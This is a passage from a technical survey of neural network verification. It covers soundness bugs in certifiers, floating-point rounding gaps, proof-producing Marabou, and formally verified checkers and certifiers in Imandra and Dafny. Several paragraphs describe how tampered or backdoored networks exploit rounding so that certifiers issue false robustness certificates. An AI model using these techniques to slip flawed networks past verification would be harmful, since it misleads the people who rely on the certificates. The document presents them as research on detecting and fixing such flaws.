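| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the eight false "sat" answers to numerical tolerances, the small violations of a constraint that a solver accepts. Suppose a certifier with a tolerance of 0.0001 checks whether y < 2.00001 in the running example. The property is true, but at x1 = 1 the output is 2, which is 0.00001 short of a violation, so the certifier may report this input as a counterexample.

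This set of problems can't reveal a false proof, because a program that always answered "unsat" would get a perfect score. In a separate test, Troxell and colleagues extended the region slightly past the nearest misclassified input. An open-source certifier, which they leave unnamed for anonymous review, reported false properties as proven.

The bug affected properties that a network can violate in several ways. In the running example, the requirement that y stay strictly between 0.5 and 2.5 is violated if y ≤ 0.5 or y ≥ 2.5. The faulty certifier checked each alternative with mixed-integer programming but returned only the result for the last one. The network can produce y ≤ 0.5 but not y ≥ 2.5, so the certifier would return "unsat" and the user would take a false property as proven. If the file listed the alternatives in the opposite order, the result would be correct. The developers accepted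 a fix that returns "sat" as soon as any alternative is possible and "unsat" only after ruling out all of them.

### Checking bounds against sample runs

A developer can also catch unsound bounds without knowing any answers. She runs the network on an allowed input and checks that every neuron's value lies within the bounds that the certifier computed. Sound bounds contain every possible value, so a single value outside them proves that there is an error, unless the gap is small enough to be due to rounding. According to Ladner and colleagues, ACT, a certifier from the University of New South Wales, includes a check of this kind.

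The faulty ReLU rule that left out its constant is easy to catch this way. For h between -2 and 2, it uses the upper bound 0.5h instead of 0.5h + 1. In the running example, the certifier computes

ReLU(h1) ≤ 0.5·(x1 + x2) ≤ 1.

The input (1, 1) gives h1 = 2, so ReLU(h1) = 2, which is outside the bound. A quarter of the inputs in the square expose the error at one of the two neurons. A stricter check compares the neuron's output with the linear expression at the same input instead of with the final numeric bound. ReLU(h1) is greater than 0.5·h1 whenever h1 isn't zero, so almost any input exposes the error.

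Checking the bounds on neurons inside the network can also expose errors that are invisible at the output. With the mistaken bound 0.5h + 0.5, the certifier computes y ≤ 2, which is exactly right, so no output can violate it. But it also computes ReLU(h1) ≤ 1.5, which the input (1, 1) violates. About 6% of the input square exposes the error through the numeric bounds, and half of the square exposes it through the linear ones. The first neuron outside its bounds also indicates which rule to examine.

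In deeper networks, the bounds are usually much wider than the values that occur, so an unsound rule can make them narrower than is justified and they may still contain every sampled value. The check also doesn't test how the certifier uses its bounds. In the bug with several alternatives, every bound could have been correct.

### How large an error the tests can miss

One false proof on a problem with a known answer shows that a certifier is unsound, but a clean record shows only that it made no such error on the problems it answered. Zhou and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and ran them on four of SoundnessBench's convolutional networks to find out how large an error has to be before the benchmark reveals it.

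In one experiment, the modified tools discarded a random share of the new cases at each step of branch and bound. Discarding even one case makes a certifier unsound, yet the tools reported no false proofs until the share reached 38% to 45%, depending on the tool and the network. This is probably because each split produces two cases, so the list of open cases keeps growing unless the tool discards or closes about half of them. If the tool discards a smaller share, it runs out of time before it can report anything, so the test doesn't detect the error.

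In the other experiment, the tools shrank the input region and the bounds inside the network by a chosen percentage. The planted counterexamples lie in the outermost 2% of the region, so shrinking it by 3% excludes them. But no false proof appeared until the shrinkage reached 26%, and on one network α,β-CROWN produced none until 50%. Even with the counterexamples excluded, the tools usually couldn't finish a proof within the time limit. SoundnessBench is therefore better at catching large errors, such as the one in average pooling, than small ones that slightly distort a bound or miss an occasional case.

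## Real-number proofs and floating-point networks

Most certifiers' proofs leave out rounding, and tests like SoundnessBench are very unlikely to reveal its effects. Rounding usually changes a result by less than a millionth, and SoundnessBench missed deliberate errors that distorted a certifier's bounds by 20%.

Networks commonly run in single precision, a 32-bit format that keeps 24 binary digits. Between 2^24 (16,777,216) and 2^25, it can store only even numbers. The sum 2^24 + 1 falls halfway between two of them and rounds to 2^24, so the order of the operations changes the result:

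- (2^24 + 1) - 2^24 = 0
- (2^24 - 2^24) + 1 = 1

In double precision, a 64-bit format with 53 binary digits, both orders give 1. A neuron with many inputs adds many products, and there are more than 34 million ways to add even ten numbers two at a time. Software libraries choose an order that suits the processor, so the same network file can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

The running example happens to be safe in single precision. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so y is still largest along the edge x1 = 1. There, the errors in h1 and h2 add up to less than 0.0000001, and the next single-precision number above 2 is about 0.00000024 away, so the sum never rounds to more than 2. Few larger networks allow such a simple argument.

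### Two places where rounding matters

Suppose a neuron adds 2^24, 1 and -2^24. The exact sum is 1, but a certifier that adds them in that order in single precision gets 0. If it uses 0 as an upper bound, it will "prove" that the value is below 0.5, which is false even for an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers.

Suppose the certifier calculates exactly and the device uses single precision. The certifier correctly proves that the ideal value is above 0.5, but the device outputs 0 because it runs a different function from the one the proof is about.

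Rounding in the certifier's own calculations has led to false results. Toby Murray's *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* describes work by Jin and colleagues on certificates that guarantee a classification won't change within a certain distance of an input. Rounding made the computed distances too large, and Jin and colleagues found misclassified inputs in the extra margin.

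### Misclassified images inside certified regions

MIPVerify is a complete certifier that writes the property as a mixed-integer program and solves it with Gurobi. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested whether MIPVerify's verdicts held for networks running in PyTorch. They trained one small convolutional network on handwritten digits and another on small colour photographs, then ran each with five of PyTorch's convolution methods, two on a CPU and three on a GPU. All five use the same weights and are mathematically equivalent.

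For each network, Jia and Rinard took 32 images that MIPVerify could certify and adjusted their brightness until the certificate only just held. They then searched the certified region for an image that the running network would put in a different class. They found one in 82 of the 320 combinations of image and method. The Winograd method, which computes convolutions faster but with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of these. Some of the other searches failed because the solver ran out of time, so the remaining combinations aren't necessarily safe.

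CROWN, which is incomplete, did better on the same digit network. It certified 29 of the 32 original images but none of the brightness-adjusted versions, because its bounds were too loose to certify a region that ended so close to the boundary between classes. Loose bounds aren't a dependable safeguard, however. When Jia and Rinard designed a network themselves, CROWN certified it, and they found misclassified inputs for all five methods.

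In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) also designed networks to mislead a certifier. Their networks contained a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a certain pattern in the input triggers. A complete certifier reported them as robust even though the backdoor worked. The attack exploited rounding in the certifier's solver, whereas Jia and Rinard mainly exploited the difference between the certified network and the running one.

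Most of the leading certifiers still assume real arithmetic, which is the assumption these attacks exploit. In 2026, Murray listed α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the tools that make this assumption both for the network and for their own calculations. ERAN and PyRAT are exceptions, to different degrees. VNN-LIB 2.0 lets the writer of a property specify 32-bit arithmetic, but a certifier still needs a method for checking the property under that arithmetic.

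### The wrong function to certify

A certifier that made no rounding errors could still be wrong about how a network behaves on a device. Murray describes backdoored networks triggered by the environment they run in, such as the order of additions or the precision of the arithmetic. Such a network can behave normally on the developer's computer and misclassify images on the user's. If the network is harmless as a function on real numbers, a certifier that analyses this function correctly has to report it as safe.

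This is an argument against the usual definition of soundness, which compares a certifier's verdict with f, the network as a function on real numbers. The user runs a different function f̂, which depends on her hardware and software. She needs to know that f̂(φ) ⊆ ψ for every f̂ that might run, and a proof of f(φ) ⊆ ψ doesn't establish that. Proofs of transformer rules, including those ProveSound checks, are normally about f as well.

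A certifier could instead analyse one particular f̂, with every operation in a fixed order, but the proof would no longer apply if a library update changed that order. Alternatively, the certifier could calculate how far any permitted order can move the result and add this to its bounds. That proof would still apply after the update, but the bounds would be looser. Most of the available remedies follow one of these two approaches.

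### Rounding outwards

The usual way to account for a certifier's own rounding errors is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In single precision, 2^24 + 1 then becomes the interval [2^24, 2^24 + 2]. Subtracting 2^24 leaves [0, 2], which contains the exact value, 1. This rounding widens the intervals, and the extra width accumulates through a deep network.

This interval also contains 0, the value a device would compute by adding the numbers in the same order. But if the certifier adds them in the other order, or works in double precision, it gets [1, 1], which correctly bounds the exact value even though a device may output 0. Outward rounding therefore covers the deployed network only if the analysis follows the device's operations or allows for the difference separately.

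PyRAT uses interval arithmetic with outward rounding, and its guarantee about rounding holds only on CPUs. Murray presents this arithmetic as a remedy for rounding in the certifier's own calculations, and does not include PyRAT among the certifiers that are sound for a network's floating-point execution. A PyRAT proof is therefore probably best read as a reliable statement about the real-number network.

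ERAN's DeepZ and DeepPoly also widen their bounds to allow for rounding in the network. Jia and Rinard note that this kind of allowance assumes the network computes each weighted sum directly, so a device that uses Winograd convolutions would need a different analysis. They suggest that developers of such certifiers state which implementations their results cover.

### Solvers and coarser numbers

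A complete certifier also needs a reliable solver. Jia and Rinard consider replacing Gurobi with a solver that works with exact fractions. Nobody had shown that such a solver would be fast enough for neural networks, and the code that sets up the problem would have to be exact too. The answer would hold only for a network that runs in exact arithmetic, which no deep-learning library they knew of provided. They regard a solver that rounds conservatively as more practical, though it too would have to match how the network runs.

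FMIPVerify includes the network's floating-point arithmetic in its mixed-integer program by enclosing the rounded values in intervals of real numbers. Its developers tested it on images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of those on which Murray tested his own method, which were already small by current standards.

Another option is to change the network so that rounding errors can be removed. Suppose every neuron's value is a multiple of some step s0 and every weight a multiple of s1. Every exact weighted sum is then a multiple of s0·s1. If the device's error is always less than half of s0·s1, rounding its result to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum. All implementations with errors below that limit then compute the same values that the proof assumes. However, developers have to train a network to work with these coarser numbers. In 2020, Jia and Rinard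 judged that researchers had studied the robust training and verification of such networks much less than that of ordinary ones.

### Verifying the network's program

General program verifiers can analyse floating-point operations exactly as a program performs them. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, by Edoardo Manino and colleagues, evaluates eight of these verifiers on networks that the researchers converted to C code. Unlike an ONNX file, the C code fixes the order of additions. A proof therefore covers the deployed network if the device runs that code and the compiler preserves the order.

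The benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, has 912 problems of increasing size, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. For functions with one input, Manino and colleagues could find the right answer by trying every 32-bit number. Some textbook properties turned out to be false in single precision. For example, the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases on the real numbers, but in single precision it equals 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029. A certifier that bounds SoftSign by evaluating it at both ends of an interval, which is correct for real numbers, would therefore be very slightly wrong about the function that runs.

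Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per problem. On average, they answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly:

| Program verifier | Correct answers | False alarms | False proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
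| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

On average, the eight verifiers solved 42% of the problems on single layers but only 3% of those on networks for control tasks from the neural network competition. None of them solved any problems on a set of networks that estimate probability densities. All ten of PeSCo's false proofs were on networks that encode logical formulas.

Some of the errors came from functions such as the exponential, which C programs take from a mathematical library. When Manino and colleagues added the source code of one such library, almost all of CBMC's and Pinaka's wrong answers on the affected problems disappeared. With the same change, CPAChecker and PeSCo answered more of these problems, but mostly incorrectly.

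The benchmark has helped developers find bugs. When Manino and colleagues ran old versions of ESBMC, a tool they help develop, they found a sharp rise in false proofs around 2022 and 2023. The cause was an error in an unrelated part of the program, which nobody had noticed until the first version of the benchmark came out. The number of wrong answers then fell from 295 to zero. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 problems but gave ten wrong answers, while the 2026 version gave no wrong answers but solved only 114 problems.

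### A Lipschitz certificate that allows for rounding

A simple precaution would be to certify a slightly larger region than the one claimed, for example pixel changes of up to 0.1 when claiming only 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing, because nobody has shown that the margin is large enough. Murray shows how to calculate a sufficient margin for one type of certifier.

If a function has a Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most L·d. In the running example, each layer of weights has a constant of √2 and ReLU has a constant of 1, so y has a constant of √2·√2 = 2. At the centre of the input square y = 0, so y stays below 2.5 at every input less than 1.25 away. The corners are 1.41 away, so this calculation doesn't prove the original property, but it takes almost no time.

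A classifier's margin m is the winning class's score minus a competitor's. If m(x) > L·ε for every competitor, where L is a Lipschitz constant of m, no input within distance ε of x can change the classification. This guarantee holds only in real arithmetic. In single precision, for example, (2^24 + x) - 2^24 evaluates to 0 at x = 1 and to 2 at the next number above 1. A larger L can't fix this, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close the two inputs are.

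Murray keeps the real-number constant and bounds the rounding separately. Write m̂ for the margin that the device computes. Let E_centre be a limit on the difference between m̂ and m at x, and E_ball a limit on the same difference anywhere within ε of x. For any input x' in that region,

- m̂(x') ≥ m(x') - E_ball
- m(x') ≥ m(x) - L·ε
- m(x) ≥ m̂(x) - E_centre

Combining the three gives the corrected check:

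m̂(x) > L·ε + E_centre + E_ball.

The program calculates the two error limits layer by layer. If the values entering a layer are off by at most D, the values leaving it are off by at most α·D + β. The factor α is slightly larger than the layer's Lipschitz constant. The term β covers the new rounding errors and grows with the size of the values. For a weighted sum of n products, the relative allowance for rounding is (1 + u)^n - 1, where u is 2^-24 in single precision. With 784 inputs, this is about 0.005%. The allowance is valid for any order of additions. The program also checks that no value can become too large for the format to store.

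Murray tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion MNIST), photographs (CIFAR-10), particle-physics data (HIGGS) and two sets of handwritten characters (EMNIST). The table below gives the percentage of test inputs that the network classified correctly and the certifier certified. "Measured" means the certifier also ran the network in double precision, which gives tighter estimates of the rounding error.

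| Test set | Lipschitz, real numbers | Lipschitz, 32-bit | Lipschitz, 32-bit, measured | ERAN, real numbers | ERAN, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| HIGGS | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 | not tested | not tested |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
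| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

The check loses little certified accuracy except on CIFAR-10, where its basic version loses more than half. CIFAR-10's inputs are much larger relative to the distance ε, and rounding errors grow with the inputs while L·ε does not. Network size doesn't explain the loss, since the network for 62 character classes has the same architecture and loses less than one percentage point.

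ERAN loses far more on most of the networks because it adds an allowance for every product, and these allowances compound during back-substitution. The table somewhat overstates ERAN's performance because Murray used a modified version that undercounts the rounding. The 32-bit analysis that comes with ERAN certified 0.02% or less on every image set except MNIST. However, the developers had trained all of these networks for Lipschitz certification, which probably favours Murray's method. The two tools also certify regions of different shapes.

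Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant, but the certifier is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines that has not been proven correct. The theory doesn't cover smooth activation functions such as tanh, or hardware that departs from the standard rules of rounding. Even TensorFlow, a common library, replaces very small 32-bit numbers with zero, so Murray ran the networks with other software.

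### How large the discrepancies are

Defenders of real-number certifiers can reply that these discrepancies are tiny and affect only inputs that the network almost misclassified. Murray's measurements partly support this. He examined a formally verified certifier that calculates with exact fractions, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network. He found false certificates for all three networks he tried, but only at distances between 0.00000004 and 0.000002, whereas people normally certify these networks at distances of 0.141 to 0.3. He found no false certificates when he started from ordinary test images and used these normal distances.

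Manino and colleagues found similar evidence. They translated 208 competition problems with known counterexamples into C code, and the counterexamples remained valid in all but two.

The reply is weaker for complete certifiers. Their advantage over tools like CROWN is that they can certify regions that reach almost to the boundary between classes, but certificates for these regions are especially sensitive to rounding. Jia and Rinard found their misclassified images in such regions.

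The exact certifier can issue false certificates if someone has tampered with the network. Murray altered the digit network's parameters so that its rounding errors grew about a millionfold, while its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The exact certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the normal distance, and at least 24 of those certificates were false. On similarly altered networks for clothing and photographs, at least 204 (2.5%) and 370 (7.9%) of the certificates issued were false. The altered networks were nearly the same as the originals as functions on real numbers, so the exact certifier could not tell them apart. The corrected certifier issued no certificates for any of the altered networks at these distances.

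Lower precision makes the discrepancies larger even without tampering. When Murray ran the original networks in a 16-bit format, he found false certificates for distances of up to 0.009, several per cent of the distances people normally certify. At this precision, the corrected check's allowance, (1 + u)^n - 1, is about 3.5 for the 3,072 inputs of a colour photograph, so the possible error is several times the size of the values themselves. Neither Murray's certifier nor the modified ERAN certified any inputs in 16-bit arithmetic. Many accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits, which should keep the errors smaller, but Murray's analysis doesn't yet cover them.

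## Machine-checked answers and machine-checked certifiers

Tests can expose an unsound certifier, but one that passes them all may still return a wrong "unsat". To get a stronger guarantee, researchers have tried having the certifier output a proof with each answer, which a small separate program checks, or proving that the certifier's own code is correct.

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, argue for checking certifiers' answers. They say certifiers have more than 20,000 lines of code, which makes bugs inevitable, and point out that an "unsat" answer usually comes with no evidence.

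### What a proof of "unsat" contains

A single counterexample disproves a property. Proving a true property, such as y < 2.5, requires dividing the inputs into cases and showing that none contains a counterexample.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) introduced such proofs for Marabou. Each proof is a tree. Every branching point splits on the sign of one ReLU's input, and every leaf contains a reason why its case is impossible. For the running example, the leaves can be the four sign cases from the hand calculation. The network is linear in each case, so a leaf only has to show that a set of linear constraints has no solution.

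These trees can become very large, since each additional ReLU can double the number of leaves. A cleverer format may not help, because a method that gave a short proof for every true property would imply that NP = coNP, as Isac and colleagues point out. Whether NP = coNP is a major open problem, and the equality may well be false.

### The Farkas lemma

The Farkas lemma states that any system of linear equations and inequalities either has a solution or has constraints that can be multiplied by suitable weights and added up to give a false statement, such as 0 ≥ 0.5, but never both. The weights on inequalities must not be negative.

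Suppose h1 and h2 are both at least 0. Then y = 2·x1, so a counterexample to y < 2.5 would need 2·x1 ≥ 2.5. The input region also requires x1 ≤ 1. Multiplying the second inequality by 2 gives 2 ≥ 2·x1. Adding this to the first gives 2 + 2·x1 ≥ 2.5 + 2·x1, and cancelling leaves 0 ≥ 0.5. The other cases work in the same way:

| Case | Inequalities | Weights | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 ≥ 2.5; x1 ≤ 1 | 1, 2 | 0 ≥ 0.5 |
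| h1 ≥ 0, h2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 ≥ 2.5; x1 ≤ 1; x2 ≤ 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 ≥ 0.5 |
| h1 ≤ 0, h2 ≥ 0 | x1 - x2 ≥ 2.5; x1 ≤ 1; x2 ≥ -1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 ≥ 0.5 |
| h1 ≤ 0, h2 ≤ 0 | 0 ≥ 2.5 | 1 | 0 ≥ 2.5 |

Such weights prove that a case is impossible. A counterexample would satisfy every inequality in the row and therefore their weighted sum, but nothing satisfies 0 ≥ 0.5. The other half of the lemma, that suitable weights exist whenever the constraints have no solution, is harder to prove, but a checker doesn't need it because the certifier has already supplied the weights.

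Marabou's proofs are slightly more compact. They store weights only for the equations, and the checker works out the rest from the bounds on the variables. Write r1 and r2 for the outputs of the two ReLUs. When both signs are positive, the equations are

- x1 + x2 - h1 = 0
- x1 - x2 - h2 = 0
- r1 + r2 - y = 0
- h1 - r1 = 0
- h2 - r2 = 0

With a weight of 1 on each, they add up to 2·x1 - y = 0. But x1 is at most 1 and y is at least 2.5, so the left side is at most -0.5 and can't be 0. The leaf therefore needs only the list (1, 1, 1, 1, 1).

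The weights don't have to be exact. If rounding changed the last one to 0.999, the sum would be 2·x1 - y - 0.001·h2 + 0.001·r2. Since h2 and r2 both lie between 0 and 2 in this case, the sum would be at most -0.498, which is still negative. For the property y < 2.001, the same error would raise the maximum from -0.001 to 0.001, and the checker would reject the proof even though the property is true.

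The checker can't make the opposite mistake of accepting a false bound. Suppose a certifier with the faulty ReLU rule "proves" that y < 1.5. The input (1, 0) gives y = 2 and satisfies all the constraints of the case it falls in, so no weights the certifier could output would lead to a contradiction.

### Proofs from Marabou

Marabou solves linear programs with the simplex algorithm, which adds multiples of equations to one another. Isac and colleagues changed Marabou to record these multiples, so when it finds that a case is impossible, it already has the weights for that leaf.

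Marabou also tightens the bounds on variables as it runs, often many thousands of times. For each variable, it keeps one list of weights for the current lower bound and one for the current upper bound, and updates them whenever a bound improves. Storing a separate proof of each new bound would take too much memory.

Some bounds don't follow from the equations alone. For example, if ReLU(h) is at most 5, then h is also at most 5, but only because of how ReLU is defined. Marabou records such a step as a lemma and names the rule it used. The checker has a fixed list of permitted rules.

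To check a proof, the program goes through the tree. At each split, it confirms that the two branches are the two linear halves of a ReLU in the network. At each leaf, it confirms that the weights give a contradiction. Checking a proof is far simpler than finding one because the checker doesn't have to choose splits or solve linear programs.

Isac and colleagues tried the method on 45 of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, with four properties each. Marabou returned "unsat" on 113 of the 180 problems, and its proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected only 77 leaves, but they were spread over 16 problems, so 97 proofs passed in full. Isac and colleagues then gave the constraints from each rejected leaf to cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic. It confirmed every set of constraints as unsatisfiable in under 20 seconds. Marabou's results were therefore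 right, but some of the weights in its proofs were wrong, probably because of rounding.

Producing the proofs added an average of 5.7% to Marabou's running time. The runs compared had several of Marabou's bound-tightening methods switched off, because the proof format didn't cover them yet. Marabou's preprocessing ran before proof production began, so the checker could miss an error there.

### A checker that has itself been proven correct

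Isac and colleagues' checker was an ordinary C++ program that calculated in floating point, so users had to trust that it was correct. In 2025, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues replaced it with a checker that they proved correct, described in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. Imandra is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so the proof applies to the same program that runs. The new checker calculates with exact numbers of any length, which rules out rounding errors.

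They proved that if the checker accepts a proof tree, no values satisfy the equations, bounds and ReLU constraints at its root. The argument has three parts:

1. If the checker accepts a leaf, the leaf's constraints have no solution. This is the easy half of the Farkas lemma, which took nearly 200 lines in Imandra, including the supporting lemmas.
2. A split loses nothing. Any solution of the constraints before the split also satisfies the constraints of at least one branch.
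3. If neither branch has a solution, the constraints before the split have none either. Applying this from the leaves upwards reaches the root.

A tree that drops a case at a split would leave out part of the input region. In the running example, dropping the case h1 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ 0 would leave out a quarter of the input square. Imandra's version of the tree requires two branches at every split, and the checker confirms that the split matches a ReLU in the network.

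Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on two sets of problems, one about predicting collisions between vehicles and one about steering a robot. The times are averages per problem:

| Problems | ReLUs in the network | Proofs checked | Marabou's solving time | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 137 | 276 | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 180 | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

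Both checkers accepted every proof. The verified one was thousands of times slower than the C++ program on the first set and about 900 times slower on the second, and it took over four times as long as Marabou had needed to solve the problems. Desmartin and colleagues suspect that the slowness is partly due to exact arithmetic and to their use of simple lists, which are easy to reason about but slow to search.

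The networks are tiny, and the test covered only proofs smaller than 5 megabytes, which excluded 50 of the 506 Marabou produced. Desmartin and colleagues also switched off the lemmas based on the definition of ReLU, which Marabou needs for larger problems. The Imandra program can process these lemmas, but nobody has proven that part of it sound.

### Proofs about a smaller network

One way to shorten a proof is to prove the property for a simpler network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a proof in two parts. The first shows that the property holds for the simpler network. The second shows that the simpler network's possible outputs include everything the original can output, so the property also holds for the original.

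They take the simplification from CORA, which merges neurons with similar bounds. It removes these neurons and adds an interval to the next layer that covers whatever they could have contributed. In the running example, ReLU(h2) always lies between 0 and 2, so removing it gives

y = ReLU(h1) + (some number between 0 and 2).

This is never more than 4, so a proof of y < 4.5 needs only the bounds on the two ReLUs, with no split. The simpler network is too imprecise to prove y < 2.5. At x1 = x2 = 1 it allows outputs from 2 to 4, which looks like a counterexample, but the original network outputs exactly 2. The procedure would then have to put the neuron back and try again. In a large network with many similar neurons, it could probably remove some of them and still prove the property.

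The procedure is also meant to save work by leaving proofs until last. A certifier first uses all its usual shortcuts to look for a simpler network on which the answer is "unsat", and Marabou then produces a proof for that network. Elboher and colleagues expect smaller proofs as a result, but they describe the work as preliminary and leave the implementation and measurements for later.

Duong and colleagues' certifier, NeuralSAT, can also output proofs. Designers of proof formats for such tools have to decide how much each leaf should contain. A proof could list only the cases, which in the running example are four sign combinations, and leave the checker to find every contradiction. The file would be much smaller than one with all the weights, but the checker would need a linear-programming solver, and users would have to trust that solver unless it produced weights of its own.

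### A certifier verified in Dafny

Proving an existing certifier's code correct takes much more work than proving a checker correct. Desmartin and colleagues consider it close to infeasible for a mature tool like Marabou. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) made the task manageable by choosing a very simple kind of certifier. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks that code meets a written specification.

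The certifier uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a network's outputs can change. If the winning class leads every other class by more than the relevant constant times ε, no change to the input of size ε or less can alter the classification. The method comes from a certifier by Klas Leino and colleagues, in which Tobler and colleagues found three ways to obtain false certificates:

- **Small weights.** The code repeatedly divides a vector by its length. To avoid dividing by zero, it adds 0.000000001 to the length first. If the weights are very small, this addition is larger than the length itself, so the vector shrinks and the Lipschitz constant comes out too low.
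- **Ties.** The code was meant to leave the winning class out of the comparison, but it left out every class with the same score. If all the classes tied, it had nothing to compare and certified the input for any ε.
- **Rounding.** For extremely small weights, floating-point arithmetic gave a Lipschitz constant of zero, and the program then certified everything.

The error with small weights can make most of a program's certificates wrong. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which hardly changes what the network computes. With Leino and colleagues' program, 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were then both correctly classified and certified at ε = 1.58. For 8,682 of the certified images, Tobler and colleagues found a misclassified image within that distance.

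There was also a problem in the mathematics. Leino and colleagues estimate how much each layer can stretch a vector with a method that approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, the estimate is too low and the certificate may be false. Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration instead, which approaches the value from above. For a table of weights M, it works as follows:

1. Replace M by MᵀM, the product of M's transpose and M. This squares the largest stretch.
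2. Repeat this n times in total.
3. Take the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. This is never less than the largest stretch of the final table.
4. Take the square root of the result n times, to undo the squaring.

In the running example, the first layer has the entries 1, 1, 1 and -1, and stretches every vector by a factor of √2, or about 1.4142. With no repetitions, the method gives a limit of 2. One repetition gives 1.68, two give 1.54, and eleven give 1.4145. The second layer also stretches by at most √2, so eleven repetitions lower the limit for the whole network from 2.83 to just above 2. With the looser limit, a certifier could guarantee y < 2.5 only up to a distance of 0.88 from the centre of the input square. The tighter limit extends this distance to almost 1.25.

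The program has to calculate square roots too, using an ancient method whose estimates also stay above the true value. For √2, it gives 2, then 1.5, then 1.4167. To keep the numbers manageable, the program cuts them off after 16 decimal places and adds an allowance for the removed digits.

### What Dafny proves, and what it assumes

The Dafny verifier confirms that the computed Lipschitz constants are never too small and that the final comparison is correct, so whenever the program certifies an output, every input within distance ε of the original gets the same class. The guarantee covers the code itself, and the certifier uses exact fractions, so its own calculations involve no rounding.

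Tobler and colleagues' proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the two facts behind steps 1 and 3 as axioms, without proving them in Dafny. Mathematicians proved all three long ago, so the remaining risk is a mistake in writing them down.

Tobler and colleagues trained three networks to have small Lipschitz constants and ran the certifier on each network's test images:

| Test set | Hidden neurons | ε | Correct | Certified | Correct and certified | Time to compute constants |
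|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1,024 | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.74% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 1,664 | 0.25 | 89.1% | 83.65% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 1,536 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 46.12% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

The program computes the constants once per network, then certifies each output in about 8 milliseconds. Leino and colleagues' unverified program certified at most 0.3 percentage points more images on the same networks, so using the verified program loses very few certified images. The larger limitation is that it accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, which are poor at classifying photographs. With more advanced networks, unverified certifiers had already reached 78.1% on CIFAR-10 at the same distance.

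The guarantee also treats the network as a function on real numbers. Murray later tampered with networks to make this same certifier give wrong results, as he reports in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*.

### What users still have to trust

The trusted code is the software that must be free of error for an answer to be believable. The two approaches leave different software in it:

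| | Marabou with the Imandra checker | The certifier verified in Dafny |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted code | Imandra; the code that turns the network and property into equations and starting bounds | Dafny and its compiler; the code that reads the weights and outputs |
| Code that can contain bugs without causing a false "proven" | Marabou's search and its linear-programming solver | The code that trains the network |
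| What it can prove | Linear conditions on inputs and outputs | That a classification stays the same within a distance ε |
| Extra work for each answer | Producing and checking a proof | None |

The Imandra theorem takes the starting bounds as given, which is easy to overlook. In the running example, if the constraints already include r2 ≤ 2, the case h1 ≤ 0 needs no second split, because y equals r2 there and can't reach 2.5. If the code that computed the bounds had wrongly produced r2 ≤ 1, the checker would accept a proof built on that false bound. Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend the theorem towards specification languages such as Vehicle, and the proof would then cover more of this translation.

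Proof checking lets developers change the certifier freely. If a new search method contains a bug, the checker rejects the resulting proof, so the user gets no answer rather than a false one. After a change to the Dafny certifier, someone may have to repair its correctness proof before anyone can rely on it again. But its users never have to store or check a proof for each answer, and difficult inputs can't produce unmanageably large ones.

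### Why the fastest certifiers are the hardest to cover

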